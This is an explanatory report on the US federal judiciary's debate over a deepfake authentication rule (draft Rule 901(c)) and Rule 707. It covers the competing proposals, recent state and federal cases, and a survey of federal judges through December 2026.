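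Capra's latest version is a working draft dated September 15, 2026, which the committee has not approved. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an exception for a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. For example, a prosecutor in a voice-cloning fraud case could play the fraudulent call without having to show that it was real. If the judge admits a disputed item, the opponent can still challenge it before the jury.

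That right has limits, because the draft is also meant to curb the liar's dividend. The April note encourages judges to use Rule 403 to exclude general evidence that nothing can be trusted. It cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. Judges can also stop lawyers from arguing, without any foundation, that a recording is fake.

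### How much evidence gets a challenger past the first step?

Capra has proposed adding a list of facts that could support a challenge. According to Brinsa, the list includes missing metadata (the hidden information about when and how a device made a file), inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits and audio glitches. It also includes gaps in the chain of custody, the absence of the original file, the proponent's known use of generative AI, and independent evidence that contradicts the item.

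This should help challengers who cannot pay for a forensic expert, but some of the facts are weak evidence of fabrication. People routinely forward clips through messaging apps that strip metadata, and they lose or replace their phones. A gap in custody shows only that someone had an opportunity to tamper with a file. If judges treated one gap as enough, the first step would stop very few challenges.

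The April draft also leaves open whether a defendant could trigger an inquiry just by swearing that she never left the message. A jury could believe her, which is normally all that a sufficiency standard requires. But her denial could equally mean that someone impersonated her or edited a recording without generative AI, and she has an obvious motive to lie. Capra insists that a broad claim of "deepfake" should not trigger an inquiry, which suggests that he would want more, such as phone records showing no call at that time.

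### The voicemail under each rule

Suppose the defendant has those phone records and an expert who hears signs of synthesis in the voicemail. The plaintiff has a witness who has known the defendant for years and recognizes her voice. A reasonable jury could go either way on this evidence. The outcome then depends on which rule applies and, under most of the rules, on how likely the judge thinks the voicemail is to be fake.

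| Rule | Judge thinks 40% likely fake | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | Jury hears it | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| Grimm and Grossman, April 2024 | Jury hears it | Jury hears it | Judge balances value against prejudice |
| Grimm and Grossman, lower first step | Judge balances | Judge balances | Judge balances |
| Committee's draft | Jury hears it | Judge excludes it | Judge excludes it |

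Under the current rule, the judge's own estimate does not affect authentication, and she could exclude the voicemail only on another ground, such as Rule 403.

Grimm and Grossman's April 2024 version changes nothing if the voicemail is 40 or 50 percent likely to be forged, because neither is "more likely than not." With the lower first step, the defendant reaches the balancing test in all three cases. The committee's draft also gets the defendant past the first step in all three, but the plaintiff then has the burden of proof. She wins if the chance of forgery is 40 percent, because the voicemail is 60 percent likely to be real, and loses if it is exactly 50 percent. To persuade the judge that the chance is only 40 percent, she would probably need more than her witness, such as the original message on the phone company's server.

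The balancing test gives no fixed answer, but rough arithmetic shows how it compares with the committee's draft. Let *p* be the probability that the voicemail is fake, *V* its value as proof if it is real, and *H* the harm it would do if it is fake. A judge who weights the value and the harm by their probabilities would admit the voicemail only if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *H*. If *V* and *H* are equal, she admits it whenever *p* is below 50 percent, as she would under the committee's draft.

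The two approaches can lead to different rulings when the harm a fake would do and the value of a real voicemail are unequal. If the chance of a fake were 40 percent, Grimm and Grossman's rule would have the judge exclude the voicemail if that harm were at least one and a half times that value, which might be true of a vile threat in a case with plenty of other evidence. The committee's draft would let the jury hear it, unless the defendant won a separate argument under Rule 403. If the chance of a fake were 60 percent, the judge would admit the voicemail under Grimm and Grossman's rule if its value were more than one and a half times the harm, perhaps because the plaintiff had no other way to prove a genuine threat. The committee's draft would exclude it, even though there was a 40 percent chance that the defendant really had threatened her.

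## Have courts seen enough deepfakes to justify a rule?

By 2026 the committee largely agreed on what a deepfake rule should look like, but not on whether federal courts needed one. Few judges had reported a dispute over a deepfake. Some members therefore wanted to wait, while Grimm and Grossman wanted a rule in place before such disputes became common.

### The case for waiting

In 2014 the committee considered special rules for authenticating social media evidence but decided to let courts keep applying Rule 901 as it stood. Capra feared that a deepfake rule, like one for social media, would have the "MySpace problem" of being outdated by the time it took effect.

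Some judges on the committee also doubted that deepfakes were much of a problem. In April 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan said he was not sure deepfakes were "the crisis that it's been painted as," or that judges lacked the tools to deal with them. Members made similar points in May 2026, according to the minutes attached to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). One said that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that trial judges have plenty of experience with them. Another pointed out that offering a deepfake as genuine evidence is a crime, which should deter many people.

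*State v. Amyda*, a recent Iowa Supreme Court decision, supports the view that the existing rules can handle deepfake claims. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defendant argued that AI could have fabricated it, but his lawyer cited only well-known deepfakes and offered no evidence about this video. The court held that the woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video, and it upheld the conviction.

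The committee's draft would have led to the same ruling, as Capra noted after a lower Iowa court ruled the same way. But *Amyda* was an easy case because the defendant had no evidence of fabrication. If he had produced some, the woman's testimony would still have satisfied the low standard for authenticity. The trial court also let him tell the jury, without any evidence, that the video was fake.

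The law professor Ed Cheng thinks jurors will adapt without a new rule. If anyone can make a convincing fake, he argues, people will stop trusting recordings on sight and will judge them by the witness who presents them. Courts already rely on cross-examination and experts, rather than special rules, to correct jurors' misplaced faith in eyewitnesses. Capra replied that deepfakes would fool many jurors before they adapted. He also pointed out that a general distrust of video does not help anyone tell real videos from fake ones. His second point is stronger, because it would still apply after jurors had adapted, and the distrust would hurt honest parties with genuine recordings.

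### Courts do not all respond the same way

New York's highest court took a very different approach from Iowa's in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case decided in February 2026. Videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, and the furniture in them matched the real room. The court held, by four votes to three, that this match did not authenticate the videos. The majority reasoned that most fabricated videos borrow details from real places and people, and it noted that someone who had possessed the videos had technical skills.

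The dissenters objected that nobody had produced evidence of a deepfake. They warned that under the majority's ruling, a party could block a video just by suggesting it might be fake. Judge Singas contrasted the ruling with the committee's draft 901(c), which she called "eminently logical" because it requires the challenger to produce evidence first.

The Iowa court relied on the kind of matching detail that the New York majority distrusted, although the cases differ in that the victim in *Amyda* identified her own body and her attacker's hand. Federal rules do not bind either court, but many states model their own rules on them, so a federal rule could help make state practice more consistent.

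Federal judges have also had to deal with weak claims. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Nevada casino said someone had inserted speech into footage of his encounter with its security staff. His main evidence was a jolt in the video. The judge rejected the claim, but only after watching the footage and considering a forensic analyst's report and a police declaration. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a California judge refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment but said he could take his fabrication claim to the jury.

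Capra discussed these cases in his April 2026 memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. He thought a clear threshold would have saved the Nevada judge some work and might have kept an unsupported claim from the California jury. But both judges managed without one, so the cases are better evidence that a rule could be useful than that it is urgent.

### Why Grimm and Grossman did not want to wait

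Grimm and Grossman used a public comment on Rule 707, which does not deal with deepfakes, to urge the committee to propose a deepfake rule. Four other commenters did the same. One of them, the Innocence Project, warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene, much as corrupt police officers have planted contraband.

The best argument for acting early is that rulemaking is slow. If the committee waits for a wave of fakes before it starts, judges will have to apply the old standard for years. Some of the resulting mistakes may be impossible to undo if Grossman and Grimm are right to doubt that jurors can disregard a fake. Delfino told Law360 in 2024 that the committee's caution would leave judges without the tools they needed for at least three to five years.

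An unnecessary rule would also have drawbacks. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that a deepfake rule would encourage parties to make deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. But if judges applied the first step strictly, the rule might discourage more claims than it prompted.

In earlier memoranda, Capra had written that there would be "little for Rule 901(c) to do," because he had found no reported cases. By April 2026 he had found several, and he saw "much to be said" for publishing a draft that spring. He argued that publication would not commit the committee to anything, because the comment period would last until the following year and the committee could withdraw the rule if few deepfakes had turned up by then.

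### What the survey of judges could and could not count

The committee also tried to measure the problem. At a meeting in November 2025, Judge Jesse Furman, who had succeeded Schiltz as chair, suggested working with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. On January 15, 2026, the center sent a survey to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and to judges of the Court of International Trade and the Court of Federal Claims. The survey closed on January 30.

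The center received 931 responses, a rate of 45 percent. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had each seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges in two years. Most of these judges said the challenges arose in civil cases.

Even that figure may be too high, because not every reported challenge involved a suspected deepfake. The center could trace only a few of the cases, and one was about whether a lawyer could show the jury a zoomed-in clip. On the other hand, more than half of the judges did not respond, and the survey left out state courts, where Furman thought deepfakes might appear first, for example in family cases.

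The more serious limitation is that judges could report only the challenges they knew about, and a fake that nobody suspects goes unchallenged. The count would be low if deepfakes were rare, but also if most of them went undetected.

One judge's response shows how fabricated evidence can go unrecorded in court. An informant in Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to an innocent person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and no judge ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*.

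Brinsa points out that nobody has shown that AI produced the Texas evidence. It is therefore an example of the survey's blind spot, not of a deepfake. Draft 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence mostly do not apply before a grand jury.

The fakes that judges catch may also be unusually bad ones, and catching those is little evidence that a judge would notice a good one. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski of California noticed that a supposed witness in a video spoke in a monotone and that her mouth did not match her words. Capra called the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever." Kolakowski dismissed the case as a punishment, but she remained suspicious of other exhibits and said that she did not have the time, money or expertise to examine them.

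In the same survey, 55 percent of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge said the authenticity rules should change, compared with five of the 15 who had faced one. Fifteen judges are too few to support much of a conclusion, though opponents of a rule could argue that experience makes judges less worried.

The answers about screening fit less well with the view that courts already require evidence before taking a deepfake claim seriously. Of the judges who had not dealt with a deepfake challenge, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing from the challenger. But of the judges who had dealt with one, eight told the center they had required a showing and nine said they had not. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that practice is less settled than *Amyda* implies.

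### Would judges do better than jurors?

The committee's draft would give judges more responsibility for deciding what is real, which assumes that they can do it well. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) introduces a forthcoming article on this kind of assumption. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that the present system assumes, without saying so, that judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

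Shapiro raised the same difficulty in May 2026, asking how a challenger could produce enough evidence to trigger the rule if nobody can detect a good deepfake. She also doubted that making the judge a gatekeeper would help much.

Capra answered that there are often clues outside the recording, such as which device it came from and whether it was stored among genuine files. His memorandum quotes the forensic examiner Lars Daniel, who recommends examining the phone or computer, not just the file. If someone produces a screenshot of a threatening message but the phone's message database and backups contain no trace of the message, the screenshot is probably fake. A judge can understand this evidence even if nothing looks wrong with the picture.

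Capra also expects judges to improve with practice because they will see many disputed recordings. This argument is less convincing, because hearing examples hardly helped the listeners Mai and colleagues tested, and judges seldom find out for certain whether they were right about an exhibit.

Jurors, like a judge, could weigh evidence from a phone. The advantage of having a judge decide first is that jurors never hear a recording she finds is probably fake. This is true even if she is no better than they are at seeing or hearing that a recording is fake.

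### From the May meeting to December 2026

The committee discussed both its AI drafts on May 7, 2026. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the deepfake rule for comment, but the Justice Department said it was not ready. Furman, like Grimm and Grossman, thought deepfakes differ from older forgeries. He suggested that public comments might supply useful information even if the committee was not ready to propose a rule. One member objected that the committee normally publishes only rules it is prepared to adopt.

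Because members disagreed so much, Furman proposed hearing from AI experts and trial lawyers at the fall meeting, and the committee did not vote. In his report to the Standing Committee ten days later, Furman wrote that a deepfake amendment was "not warranted," at least for now, citing the survey and the small number of court cases. The committee would keep improving its draft so that it could act quickly if it changed its mind.

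The committee also postponed Rule 707. Of the 59 comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Members preferred a revised version that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. They agreed that these changes would require a second round of public comment but decided to wait until experts had reviewed the draft in the fall.

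The Standing Committee approved a proposed change to Rule 104(b) for public comment. The change would remove the confusing idea of "conditional" relevance, but judges would still ask only what a jury could reasonably find, so it would not raise the standard for a suspected deepfake. In September, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) listed Rule 707 and draft 901(c) only as still under consideration.

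The experts were due to meet in Boston on October 15. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the session's purpose was to decide whether the two drafts were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause problems for US courts, and OpenAI said judges might have no reliable way to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

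If OpenAI is right, waiting for detection software to solve the problem makes little sense. But its warning strengthens Shapiro's objection, because a challenger who cannot rely on detection software will need some other evidence that the recording is fake.

The project appears to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. The obstacles include the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI and the slow pace of rulemaking.

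As of December 2026, both drafts remain proposals, and courts still apply the existing rules. The deepfake rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest, if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026. Because the committee missed that summer, it cannot expect either rule to take effect before December 2029, six years after Grimm and Grossman first presented their concerns in Minneapolis.
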